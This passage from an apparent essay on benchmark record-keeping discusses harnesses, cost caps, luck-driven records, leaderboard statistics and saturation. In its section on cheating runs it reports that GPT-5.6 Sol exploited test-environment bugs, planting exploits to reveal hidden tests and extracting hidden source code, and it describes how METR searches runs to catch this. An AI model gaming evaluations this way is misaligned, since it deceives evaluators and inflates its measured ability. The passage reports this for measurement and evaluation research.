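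OpenAI had argued for the second kind of test before Astra came out. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol scored 38.3% and produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI had an obvious interest in the higher figure, but it also uses both settings in ChatGPT and Codex. A common harness puts a company's models at a disadvantage if it removes something they were trained to rely on.

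The case against custom harnesses rests on software written for particular games. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game it had a hand-crafted harness for and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Much of the credit for that 97.1% belongs to the people who wrote the harness. Retained reasoning and compaction contain no knowledge of any particular game, so they are much easier to defend. The Decoder also reported that François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, said letting companies use different settings creates "a potential parity issue", but that he finds this acceptable if the settings and costs are clear.

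METR takes a third approach. It tries harnesses for each model on a small set of development tasks, picks a suitable one, and then runs the model on separate test tasks. This gives each model a fair chance without fitting the harness to those tasks, but it leaves more to the tester's judgment.

A series should not mix results from different harnesses. In its launch coverage, the news site TNW compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, as it later admitted in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. A similar comparison put Sol's 38.3% ahead of the 30.2% that ARC Prize had measured for Claude Opus 5. Sol's figure came from a different harness and from the public games, whereas ARC Prize tests on semi-private ones. The choice of games also affects scores, since Sol scored both 13.3% and 7.8% on the official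 harness with different sets of games.

### Effort settings and substitute models

For a series of best-known scores, the natural rule is to test every effort setting and keep the highest result, but testers can't always do this. According to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), the foundation had time to run Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3 only at "high", so the model's 30.2% score may be lower than it could reach. More reasoning also doesn't always raise the score. With the Standard harness, Astra scored almost 18 points higher at "none" than at "low".

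Epoch AI takes each model's highest score on each benchmark, across effort settings and hosting companies. It combines results only from models with the same name and release date, so versions of GPT-4o released on different days stay separate. A model also needs scores on at least four benchmarks to enter the index, according to Epoch AI's documentation.

This rule can credit a model with a set of scores that no single setting achieved. Suppose a model scores 80% and 60% on two benchmarks at "high", and 70% on both at "max". Each setting averages 70%, but the best scores on the two benchmarks, 80% and 70%, average 75%. The ECI uses a statistical fit instead of a plain average, but its inputs have the same problem. Its scores describe what a model can do when the user picks the best setting for each kind of task. Trying many settings, or many private variants of a model, also makes a high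 score by luck more likely.

Sometimes a second model answers some of the tasks. Claude Fable 5 has safety filters for subjects such as biology and cybersecurity, and when a filter trips, the request can go to the older Opus 4.8 instead. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and compares AI models, found that this happened on about 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index. Evaluators could count those tasks as failures, which penalises the model when a filter catches a harmless question by mistake, or they could accept Opus's answers and score the two models as one system. The second option is closer to what customers get, but the chart should name both models.

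### Runs that cheat

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's software tasks more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, Sol put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR calculated the 50% time horizon in three ways.

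| How cheating runs count | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | none published |

Counting the runs where Sol took a shortcut as failures measures how much work it does within the rules. This may understate Sol's ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks properly if it had not found a shortcut. Counting these runs as successes treats finding the answer as equivalent to doing the work.

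Discarding the runs removes evidence on the tasks that matter most to the estimate. It left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, and the top of the resulting interval is almost 900 times the bottom. Discarding the runs would be a fair compromise only if Sol's cheating were unrelated to how hard each task was for it.

Whether Sol set a record depends on the choice. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that Sol's 11.3 hours was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, so Sol set no record under METR's usual rule. METR does not regard any of the three figures as robust, and it considers its suite unreliable above 16 hours. It concluded from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models.

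For a frontier series, counting cheating as failure is the safest rule, because a false record would otherwise stay on the curve. To catch cheating, METR searches its runs with language models and keywords, and several people then review the suspicious ones, but any undetected exploit still counts as a success. METR also thinks the wording of prompts and task instructions affects how often models cheat, so two testers with the same model and tasks could get different horizons because one stated the rules more clearly.

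### A fixed budget and unlimited attempts

FrontierMath Erdős consists of 68 conjectures posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős and still unsolved in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, chose them for their importance and difficulty. A system has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a computer check the proof. It gets one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Astra solved two of the conjectures and that four other models solved none.

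Epoch then gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and different versions of the harness. Astra solved five problems across all its attempts. Other people and AI systems were also working on the problems, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists their solutions separately.

| What counts | Conjectures solved | Share of 68 | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, one attempt each within $300 | 2 | 3% | roughly $20,000 |
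| Astra, any attempt by Epoch | 5 | 7% | over $220,000 |
| Anyone, by 29 October 2026 | 17 | 25% | unknown |

Only the 3% counts as a best-known score. The five solutions combine the best result on each conjecture from attempts that differed in number, budget and harness. Astra solved two of the conjectures in one of three attempts each, and another in two of four. If those rates held, a single well-funded attempt at every conjecture would solve about three of them, not five. Epoch published the extra solutions because they matter to mathematicians regardless of how Astra found them, but it does not count them towards Astra's score.

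The successful attempts cost between $47 and $1,384 each and less than $4,600 in total, so about 98% of the $220,000 went on attempts that failed. Quoting only the price of a successful proof would badly understate the cost of getting one. At $300 per attempt and a 3% success rate, the expected cost is about $10,000 per solution. Over all attempts, the cost was about $44,000 per solution, though some of that money went on solving the same conjectures again.

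A budget limit can be enforced incorrectly if the prices behind it are wrong. Adamczewski and Bloom explain in *FrontierMath Erdős* that OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the harness used those of GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra actually cost about twice as much, and attempts that should have stopped at $300 used $545 to $572. Epoch therefore removed one of Astra's solutions from the benchmark score, the disproof of a third conjecture, because its true cost was $405. The correction can't show what Astra would have done if it had been shown its real budget, because the model paced its work according to how much money it supposedly had left. The benchmark run also probably used closer to $37,000 of computing than the $20,000 its limits imply.

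### Score against cost

If each accepted result *i* also has a cost *c_i*, the best-known score becomes a function of two variables:

F(t, c) = max { s_i : t_i ≤ t and c_i ≤ c }.

The cost-limited best-known score is the highest score by date *t* from any system that cost no more than *c*. Without the cost limit, it is the ordinary best-known score, which shows what AI can do when someone is willing to pay for it, but growth in spending can then look like growth in ability. A cost limit prevents that, but it can hide a new ability until the cost falls.

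All twelve Astra runs exceeded ARC Prize's $10,000 limit. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, had also exceeded it on the 55 semi-private games, and ARC Prize announced a maximum cost per game in *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. The $10,000 limit is about $182 per game over 55 games. Astra's two best-known runs cost about $475 per game with the Standard harness and $342 with the Provider Adapter. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses.

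A higher score does not always cost more. For ten of Astra's twelve runs, another run was both cheaper and better. The two exceptions scored 98.6% for $17,332 and 99.9% for $18,817. Runs with less reasoning often cost more in total. The foundation's yearly competition has a much smaller computing budget of $50 for 120 tasks, or about 42 cents each.

Artificial Analysis combines several evaluations into its Intelligence Index and publishes the cost per task. In September 2026, it gave Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 66 at "max" effort, for $3.76 per task, and 65 at "xhigh", for $2.72 (Artificial Analysis, 2026), so the last point raised the cost by 38%. A series of best scores would record 66 for this model if it had no price limit, but 65 if it capped the price at $3 per task. The difference in price can be far larger for tasks that a weaker model can already do. On a set of business tasks, The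 Decoder reported costs of $3.48 per task for Claude Fable 5 and $0.03 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which scored 12 points lower.

Whether a result falls under a dollar cap also depends on companies' pricing. Fable 5.1 would have cost about $5.16 per task if Anthropic had not cut its charge for reusing stored input, so that discount alone would have brought the "max" result under a $4 cap. The cap also has to change with the suite. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1*, which uses a later version of the index, lists the model at 50 points and $10.85 per task. In November, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored slightly higher than Gemini 4 Carbon at about 17% lower cost per task. Improvements like this can raise the best score under a cap while the best score at any price stays the same.

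### An example of an admission rule

A rule for a frontier series on ARC-AGI-3 could read as follows:

1. ARC Prize ran the test on the full semi-private set, using the Standard harness.
2. The public can use the model, or could do so within 30 days of the test.
3. The result takes the first date on which the public could use the model with the tested settings.
4. Any effort setting is allowed, with one run per setting. The highest score counts, and the chart names the setting.
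5. The run cost no more than $500 per game at list prices on the day of the test.
6. Unfinished games and detected cheating count as failures. If a second model answered any requests, the chart names both models.
7. Results with another harness or a higher cost go on separate curves.

Under this rule, GPT-6 Astra enters the series at 62.7%, and its 99.9% goes on a separate curve for the Provider Adapter harness.

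## Taking the maximum and telling a record from luck

Whoever keeps the series takes the highest result. That can mean the best score of any one system, or the best result on each task regardless of which system produced it. The two numbers can differ greatly, and luck raises both.

### Two kinds of maximum

Suppose that three systems take a suite of five tasks.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Score |
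|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | solved | solved | | | | 40% |
| System B | | | solved | solved | | 40% |
| System C | | | | | solved | 20% |
| Any system | solved | solved | solved | solved | solved | 100% |

A and B share the best-known score of 40%, far below the per-task envelope of 100% in the last row.

Let *x_ij* be 1 if system *i* solves task *j* and 0 if it doesn't, and let *m* be the number of tasks. Then

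best single score = max over *i* of (1/m) Σ_j x_ij

per-task envelope = (1/m) Σ_j (max over *i* of x_ij).

The formulas differ only in whether the average or the maximum is taken first. The envelope is never below the best single score, because it includes every task the best system solved, plus any that only other systems solved. The two scores are equal when no other system solves a task that the best one fails.

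In the example, the gap comes from systems with different strengths. A single unreliable system can also produce a gap, because an envelope can combine several runs of the same system. A system with a 50% chance of solving each task scores 50% on average in one run, but over five runs it would solve about 97% of the tasks at least once.

Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) reports a best single-run score of 29% on 290 unpublished problems from the first three difficulty tiers of FrontierMath, a collection of difficult mathematics problems. Together, 127 runs of various models solved 165 of the problems, or 57%, counting a problem as solved if any run solved it. Epoch called this figure "pass@the-kitchen-sink", after pass@N, the usual name for the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in N runs. The table gives pass@N for the two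 models that Epoch studied most closely.

| Runs | GPT-5 | ChatGPT Agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 27% |
| 2 | 35% | 34% |
| 4 | 39% | 40% |
| 8 | 43% | 45% |
| 16 | 45% | 49% |
| 32 | 46% | no data |

With the same 29% chance on every problem, GPT-5 would have solved 50% of them in two runs and 75% in four. It reached only 35% and 39%, because it solved some problems nearly every time and others hardly ever. Each doubling of the runs added about one point less than the doubling before. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 would never get past 50% however often it ran, and guessed that the limit for all the models together was about 70%. As a check, it gave GPT-5 another 100 tries at each of ten unsolved problems, and the model solved none. GPT-5 might still be able to solve them with more tries, since a model with an even chance at each of ten steps would need about 700 tries to have an even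 chance of solving the whole problem.

Most of the gap between 29% and 57% arose because GPT-5 solved different problems on different runs. A single run solved 85 problems and 32 runs together solved 134, so repeating one model accounts for 49 of the 80 problems between the best single run and the envelope. Differences between models mattered less. ChatGPT Agent solved 14 problems that no other model did, probably because only it could search the web. All the GPT-5 runs together solved just one problem that no other model did.

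On the 48 unpublished problems of Tier 4, the hardest tier, the gap between the record score and the total solved across all runs later became small. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of two runs, but not the same six, so the two runs together solved eight. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, the Pro version of GPT-5.4, which came out in March 2026, solved 55% of the 20 problems that Epoch withholds from OpenAI and 25% of the other 28. That is 18 problems in total, or 38%, compared with 20, or 42%, for all runs of all models up to then combined.

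Epoch had suggested in 2025 that comparing a new record with the old envelope would show what kind of progress it was. The new system is more reliable if it solves problems that earlier ones solved only occasionally, and it has a new ability if it solves problems that none of them had solved. Earlier models had solved 17 of GPT-5.4 Pro's 18 problems at least once, so its record was mostly a gain in reliability. The remaining problem is weak evidence of a new ability, because the model seems to have found a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. In September 2026, OpenAI reported a score of 98% on Tier 4 for GPT-6 Astra. An envelope cannot exceed 100%, so it was then at most two points above the best single score.

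### When to use each

Anyone choosing one system to rely on needs the best single score. The envelope is a better guide to which tasks current AI can do at all, and so to what the next systems may do consistently. In competition mathematics, for example, Epoch AI found that GPT-5 solved a little over two-thirds of problems at the second-hardest levels Epoch examined, but solved every one of them at least once in four tries. From the single-run score alone, a tester might have concluded that almost a third of those problems were too hard for it.

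An envelope can also become a real system's score if a program can check the answers. Someone could run A, B and C on every task and submit whichever answer passed the check. That combination would score 100% in the five-task example and would belong in the frontier series as a separate system, listed with the combined cost of all three models. Without a way to check, the user couldn't tell which model's answer was right when they differed.

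On multiple-choice tests, counting a question as solved if any system has answered it correctly is nearly worthless as a measure. Ten systems guessing at random among four options would together solve about 94% of the questions by this count. FrontierMath avoids this problem because its answers are typically large integers or complicated expressions, which a model is very unlikely to guess.

Announcements that an AI has solved a famous open problem add entries to an envelope of best results, but they usually omit the number of failed attempts. Adamczewski and Bloom do not consider such demonstrations a substitute for a systematic study such as FrontierMath Erdős. Anyone who publishes an envelope should at least state the number of runs behind it, since more runs can raise it but never lower it.

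### How luck sets records

Even the best single score rises without any progress if enough systems take the test. Suppose that *n* equally good systems take a suite one after another and their scores differ only by chance. Each of the first *k* systems is equally likely to have the highest score so far, so the *k*-th system has a 1/*k* chance of setting a record. The expected number of records is therefore

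1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n.

If systems are equally good and their scores differ only by luck, ten of them will set 2.9 records on average, and a hundred will set 5.2. The first result always counts as a record, so the hundred systems would produce about four apparent improvements. Most of these would come early, since the second fifty systems would set only 0.7 records on average. Luck alone can therefore produce a series that rises quickly and then flattens, much like a real technology approaching its limit. Tied scores slightly reduce the number of records.

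The formula holds for any set of different scores in random order, even if some systems are better than others, so we can use it to test a real series quickly. Of the 38 scores on ARC-AGI-2 in ARC Prize's table, four were records, counting the first. Shuffling 38 different scores would produce 4.2 records on average. The number of records between June and November 2026 is therefore no evidence that systems were improving, and any such evidence would have to come from the size of the gains.

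Luck also inflates the record. On a suite of 100 independent tasks, a system with a true success rate of 50% will score 50% on average, with a standard error of 5 points. The best score among ten such systems will average nearly 58%. The table gives the average best score for different numbers of systems and tasks when every system's true success rate is 50%.

| Systems tested | 100 tasks | 400 tasks | 1,600 tasks |
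|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 52.8% | 51.4% | 50.7% |
| 10 | 57.7% | 53.8% | 51.9% |
| 100 | 62.5% | 56.3% | 53.1% |

Quadrupling the number of tasks halves the inflation that comes from picking the best score. Adding systems raises it more and more slowly, so going from 10 to 100 systems adds less than going from 1 to 10. The calculation assumes that the systems succeed and fail independently. Closely related systems tend to pass and fail the same tasks, so picking the best of them inflates the result less.

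A lucky record also hides later progress. If the record stands at 58% by luck, a system that is better than the record holder and has a true score of 55% has only about one chance in four of beating it, so the chart will probably not show the improvement.

### The Ladder

Competitions in machine learning met this problem early, because contestants submit hundreds of entries and adjust each one after seeing the last score. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, proposed a scoreboard that announces a new best only if it beats the old one by a set margin. They measured loss, where lower is better, but the method works the same way with scores:

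1. Choose a margin, η (eta), and start with no announced score.
2. Score the next entry on the hidden test data.
3. If its score exceeds the last announced score by more than η, round it to the nearest multiple of η and announce it.
4. Otherwise, announce the old score again and keep the new one secret.
5. Repeat from step 2.

Here is a short run with a margin of 2 points.

| Entry | Actual score | Ordinary best-known score | Needed for a new announcement | Ladder announces |
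|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.7% | 60.7% | any score | 60% |
| 2 | 61.8% | 61.8% | over 62% | 60% |
| 3 | 62.6% | 62.6% | over 62% | 62% |
| 4 | 63.9% | 63.9% | over 64% | 62% |
| 5 | 61.5% | 63.9% | over 64% | 62% |
| 6 | 65.3% | 65.3% | over 64% | 66% |
| 7 | 66.4% | 66.4% | over 68% | 66% |

The ordinary series has six records and the Ladder has three. Small gains can still add up to a record on the Ladder, because each entry is compared with the last announced score. Entry 3 scored only 0.8 points higher than entry 2, but it was far enough above the announced 60% to count. Rounding can put an announced score up to one point above or below the real one.

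Blum and Hardt defined the leaderboard error as the largest gap, at any point in the competition, between the announced score and the true score of the best entry so far. With *k* entries, *n* test items and a suitable margin, they proved that with high probability the Ladder's error is at most of the order of

(log(kn) / n)^(1/3).

An ordinary scoreboard can have an error of the order of √(k/n) if a contestant exploits it. No method can guarantee an error below the order of √(log k / n). The Ladder's guaranteed error depends only on the logarithm of the number of entries, so extra entries increase it far less. These expressions omit constant factors. As a rough illustration with all constants set to 1, k = 1,000 entries and n = 4,000 test items give an error of 50 points for the ordinary scoreboard, 16 for the Ladder and 4 for the theoretical minimum. On a suite of 100 tasks, the Ladder's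 guarantee is too weak to be useful.

The proof works because the Ladder releases so little information. Scores lie between 0 and 1 and each new announcement requires a gain of more than η, so there can be only about 1/η announcements, however many entries arrive. Blum and Hardt simulated an attacker who submits random answers to 12,000 yes-or-no questions, 4,000 of which count towards the public score. The attacker keeps the entries that happened to do better than chance and submits their majority vote. This final entry still gets about half of the other 8,000 questions right, as random guessing would, but its public score on an ordinary scoreboard rises quickly with the number of entries. A version of the attack adapted to the Ladder produced only a small bias.

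Choosing η in advance is difficult, so Blum and Hardt also designed a version that calculates the margin from the item-by-item differences between the new entry and the old best one. The margin is *s*/√*n*, where *s* is the standard deviation of those differences and *n* is the number of items. Suppose a new system gains 5 points on a suite of 100 tasks. If it solves nine tasks that the old one failed and fails four that the old one solved, the margin is 3.6 points and the record counts. If it gains 25 tasks and loses 20, the margin is 6.7 points and the record doesn't count, although the score is the same. This test is lenient, roughly at the 15% significance level, and Blum and Hardt call their use of it mainly heuristic.

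A lead of one task is never enough to count as a record. Even if the new system solves every task the old one solved and one more, its lead of 1/*n* exactly equals the margin and so does not exceed it. GPT-6.2's one-puzzle lead on ARC-AGI-2 would therefore not have counted.

When Blum and Hardt applied the Ladder to 1,785 real entries from a Kaggle contest to predict the quality of photographs, the ranking barely changed, because the contestants had not overfitted much. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the eighth and ninth of the top ten entries differed significantly from the first, so most of the order at the top could have been due to chance.

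The method has two weaknesses as a model for AI leaderboards. Contestants can get around it by opening several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the test data needed to hold the error at a given level grows in proportion to the number of accounts. The guarantee also depends on keeping small gains secret, and AI testers usually publish every score. Applying a margin to public scores still reduces the number of lucky records, but developers will have seen the small gains and can tune their next systems to them.

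### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

A company may publish only the best of many scores and never show outsiders the rest. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which looks at Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site ranks models with the Bradley-Terry method, which gives each model a strength π such that model *i* beats model *j* with probability π_i / (π_i + π_j). It then converts the strengths into points on a scale like chess ratings, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the votes. Arena is not a fixed task suite, because its prompts change constantly, but picking the best of several entries inflates its scores just as it does on a fixed suite.

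The researchers collected battles from the site between January and March 2025 and identified 10 private variants from Google and 27 from Meta, which Meta tested shortly before it released Llama 4. Arena's separate image leaderboard had another 16 from Meta. Companies didn't have to publish the results of these tests, so they could release the highest-scoring variant and drop the rest.

To measure the benefit, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a model from Cohere, where several of them worked. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger Aya model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. They also simulated testing many variants, but the paper is inconsistent about the result. The gain is about 100 points from ten variants in its summary, and about 50 points from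 20 in its main text.

LMArena, which runs the site, disputed most of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that any developer could test several variants, that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that the scores of the two identical copies were within each other's margins of error. In its own simulation, the inflation was about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, and it disappeared as new votes came in. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note, objected that the paper's simulation mixed up two effects. A company that tests 20 variants may pick one that is really better, which LMArena regards as a proper use of a benchmark, or one that was merely lucky.

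That distinction is correct, and it explains much of the disagreement over numbers. The best of 50 equally good entries scores, on average, 2.25 standard errors above its true score, so LMArena's figure of 11 points implies a standard error of about 5. The two identical Aya models had margins of roughly 20 points either way. If those are 95% intervals, the standard error was about 10, and the best of 27 identical variants would start about 20 points too high. Luck alone could have added 10 to 20 points at launch, depending on the number of votes. Anything beyond that would have to come from real differences between the variants.

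Real differences can still mislead, because a variant can be better at winning votes on Arena without being better at anything else. Singh and colleagues trained a small model on data that was 70% from Arena, and it won 49.9% of comparisons with a Llama model on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts from the site. The same model trained without Arena data won 23.5%. The two versions scored about the same on MMLU, a general knowledge test. LMArena replied that ArenaHard is a static test judged by a language model, so the experiment does not show how much a model would gain on Arena itself.

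The two sides also proposed different remedies. Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every variant's result permanently and limit how many a company can test at once, for example to three. If a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, LMArena planned to label the released model's score "provisional" until the model had collected 2,000 new votes. New votes remove the luck, but readers still can't tell from them how many variants the company tested.

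Repeated runs on a fixed suite average out the luck of a single run, but a system that happens to suit the suite's particular tasks will keep its advantage every time. To gauge this second kind of luck, whoever maintains the record of best scores can ask developers how many variants they tried, or retest the chosen variant on tasks that weren't used to choose it.

Old records on Arena can also be hard to compare with new ones. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, without any notice. The share of prompts in Russian also rose, from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. In a simulation with four models, withdrawing one halfway through such a shift changed the final ranking. A new record may therefore rest on an indirect comparison with an old one based on different prompts.

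### The records in Epoch's index

Epoch AI uses 500 random resamples of the data to calculate a 90% interval for each model's score on its Capabilities Index (ECI). The table lists every record from GPT-4 to 1 September 2026. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no intervals because Epoch defines their scores as 130 and 150.

| Release | Model | ECI | 90% interval | Gain on previous record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
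| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 126.19 | 120.78–130.06 | |
| February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 126.51 | 122.14–128.87 | 0.32 |
| April 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | 127.61 | 123.00–128.84 | 1.10 |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | 128.80 | 124.17–130.67 | 1.19 |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.00 | fixed | 1.20 |
| September 2024 | o1-mini | 136.64 | 132.97–138.02 | 6.64 |
| December 2024 | o1 | 142.67 | 140.92–143.72 | 6.03 |
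| March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 144.63 | 142.62–147.29 | 1.96 |
| April 2025 | o3 | 147.06 | 145.34–148.51 | 2.43 |
| June 2025 | o3-pro | 147.51 | 145.97–151.30 | 0.45 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.00 | fixed | 2.49 |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 150.29 | 148.88–152.47 | 0.29 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.06 | 151.28–155.05 | 2.77 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.07 | 153.04–157.24 | 2.01 |
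| February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 156.22 | 153.70–159.65 | 1.15 |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 158.55 | 156.10–161.24 | 2.33 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.71 | 158.95–164.88 | 3.16 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.48 | 159.33–165.76 | 0.77 |

Only o1-mini and o1 have intervals entirely above the previous record's. In the other 15 cases, the intervals overlap or the fixed score lies inside the other model's interval. The rise as a whole is still far too large to be luck. About 140 of the models in Epoch's table date from September 2024 or later, and 13 of them set records. If the same models had come out in random order, they would have set about 5.5 records on average, with a standard deviation of 2.

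Claude Fable 5 leads GPT-5.5 Pro by 0.77 points, but each model's interval is about 6 points wide. If the errors in the two scores were independent, the difference would have a standard error of about 2.7 points, and the chance that Fable 5 is really ahead on this index would be about 61%. The errors are probably correlated, because the scores come from overlapping sets of benchmarks and both depend on how far Epoch's scale stretches above GPT-5's 150. Shared errors cancel out in the difference, so the lead could be more certain than the overlapping intervals suggest. With a correlation of 0.9, the chance would rise to about 82%, which is still weak support for naming a new leader.

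Anyone with Epoch's 500 resamples could count how often Fable 5 comes out ahead instead of relying on this guess about the correlation. The published intervals don't allow that count because they describe each model separately.

Comparisons over a longer period are more reliable. Fable 5's interval lies entirely above that of GPT-5.2 Pro, the record holder at the end of 2025, so the best models of mid-2026 were almost certainly better than the best of 2025. GPT-5.5 Pro's 3.16-point lead over GPT-5.4 Pro is also fairly convincing, with about a 91% chance of being real even if the errors are independent.

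The table doesn't show that Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in June 2026, and it is poor evidence of a slowdown that summer, when no new model beat 162.48. Claude Opus 5 reached 161.59 in July and GPT-5.6 Sol 161.06, so four models from two companies were within 1.5 points of one another. The highest of four estimates this close is probably a little too high. If the models were equally good and their errors independent, the top score would be about 2 points above its true value on average, though shared errors would reduce that. A record that is 1 or 2 points too high could easily hide a small improvement in July.

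### Reporting a tie

The simplest honest way to report a record is to give the highest estimate, its interval and the systems whose scores are too close to tell apart from it. For the ECI, the report might read: "On 1 September 2026, Claude Fable 5 had the highest estimate, 162.48 (90% interval 159.33 to 165.76). GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were too close to rank below it." On a chart, the line can still rise to 162.48, with a hollow marker for any record whose lead is within the margin of error.

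A series that needs a single holder at all times can require each new record to beat the last by a margin, as the Ladder does. With a margin of 3 points and no rounding, seven of the 13 ECI records since September 2024 would remain: o1-mini, o1, o3, GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro. The series would end at 161.71 instead of 162.48, losing very little of the total rise. But a margin can shift the dates of records. GPT-5 scored 2.94 points above o3, 0.06 short of the margin, so the credit for that step would have gone to GPT-5 Pro two months later. Whoever keeps the series should fix the margin before the results arrive, because choosing it afterwards would let them decide which model gets the record.

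Many leaderboards publish a percentage and nothing else. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, give a test that needs only the two scores, *s₁* and *s₂*, as fractions, and the number of tasks. The standard error of the difference is

√( s₁(1 − s₁)/n + s₂(1 − s₂)/n ),

and the scores count as tied if they differ by less than 1.96 times this amount. For the scores of 95.8% and 95.0% on the 120 tasks of ARC-AGI-2, that limit is 5.3 points, so a lead of 0.8 is a tie.

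Akhtar and colleagues replace *n* with its square root by default, so that very large test sets don't dominate their comparison of 60 benchmarks. For ARC-AGI-2 this would widen the limit to 17.5 points, which is too cautious for judging a single record. The formula also treats the two systems as if they had taken different tests. When results for each task are available, comparing the systems task by task is more sensitive. If the new system solves five tasks that the old one failed and fails none that the old one solved, two equal systems would produce such a result in the new one's favor about 3% of the time.

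Testing both systems again helps if their scores vary from run to run, but it cannot make up for a shortage of tasks. By the formula above, a suite would need roughly 5,000 puzzles like those in ARC-AGI-2 to distinguish a score of 95.8% from one of 95.0% with 95% confidence.

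## Continuing the series when the tasks run out

Thousands more puzzles like those in ARC-AGI-2 could distinguish a system that scores 95.8% from one that scores 95.0%, but they would measure only a small difference in a skill both systems have almost mastered. Continuing a frontier series eventually requires different tasks and a way to connect the new results to the old ones.

### Why curves flatten near the ceiling

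Suppose that the best system's ability grows by one unit every year, and that a system of ability *x* solves each of 120 tasks with probability σ(x), where σ is the S-shaped function that METR uses for time horizons.

| Ability | Expected score | Tasks solved | Standard error of the score | Standard error of the ability estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 60 | 4.6 points | 0.18 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 88 | 4.0 points | 0.21 |
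| 2 | 88.1% | 106 | 3.0 points | 0.28 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 114 | 1.9 points | 0.43 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 118 | 1.2 points | 0.69 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 119 | 0.7 points | 1.12 |

Ability grows at the same rate every year, but the first year adds 28 tasks to the score and the fifth adds one. The random error in the score also shrinks, because scores near the maximum vary little, but it shrinks more slowly than the gains do, so ability becomes harder to estimate from the score. The standard error of the ability estimate is 1/√(n·p(1 − p)), where *n* is the number of tasks and *p* is the share solved. It grows about sixfold from the first row to the last, where it exceeds a year's progress.

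A time horizon isn't capped at 100%, so saturation shows up as a wide interval instead of a flat line. METR's method needs some failures to produce a finite horizon. In the earlier example, a system that solved all 20 tasks would not have one, because every increase in *h* would fit the results slightly better.

METR's suite came close to this point in February 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. Timothy B. Lee (2026) reported in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR put the model's horizon at 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The estimate was twice that of GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, but Lee thought the apparent acceleration might be a statistical artefact, because Opus 4.6 had failed too few tasks for a precise estimate. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post by a METR employee, the model solved 14 of the 19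 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and four of them reliably.

When the data provide little information about the upper end, the estimates depend more on the statistician's choices. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the example of regularisation, a penalty that keeps fitted values from becoming extreme. Correcting this penalty lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20% and affected those of early models less.

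### Telling a ceiling from a pause

A frontier series can go flat for reasons other than saturation, and a chart of best-known scores doesn't show which reason applies. Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, distinguished three causes: the technology has stopped improving, researchers have lost interest in the benchmark, or the scores have reached its ceiling.

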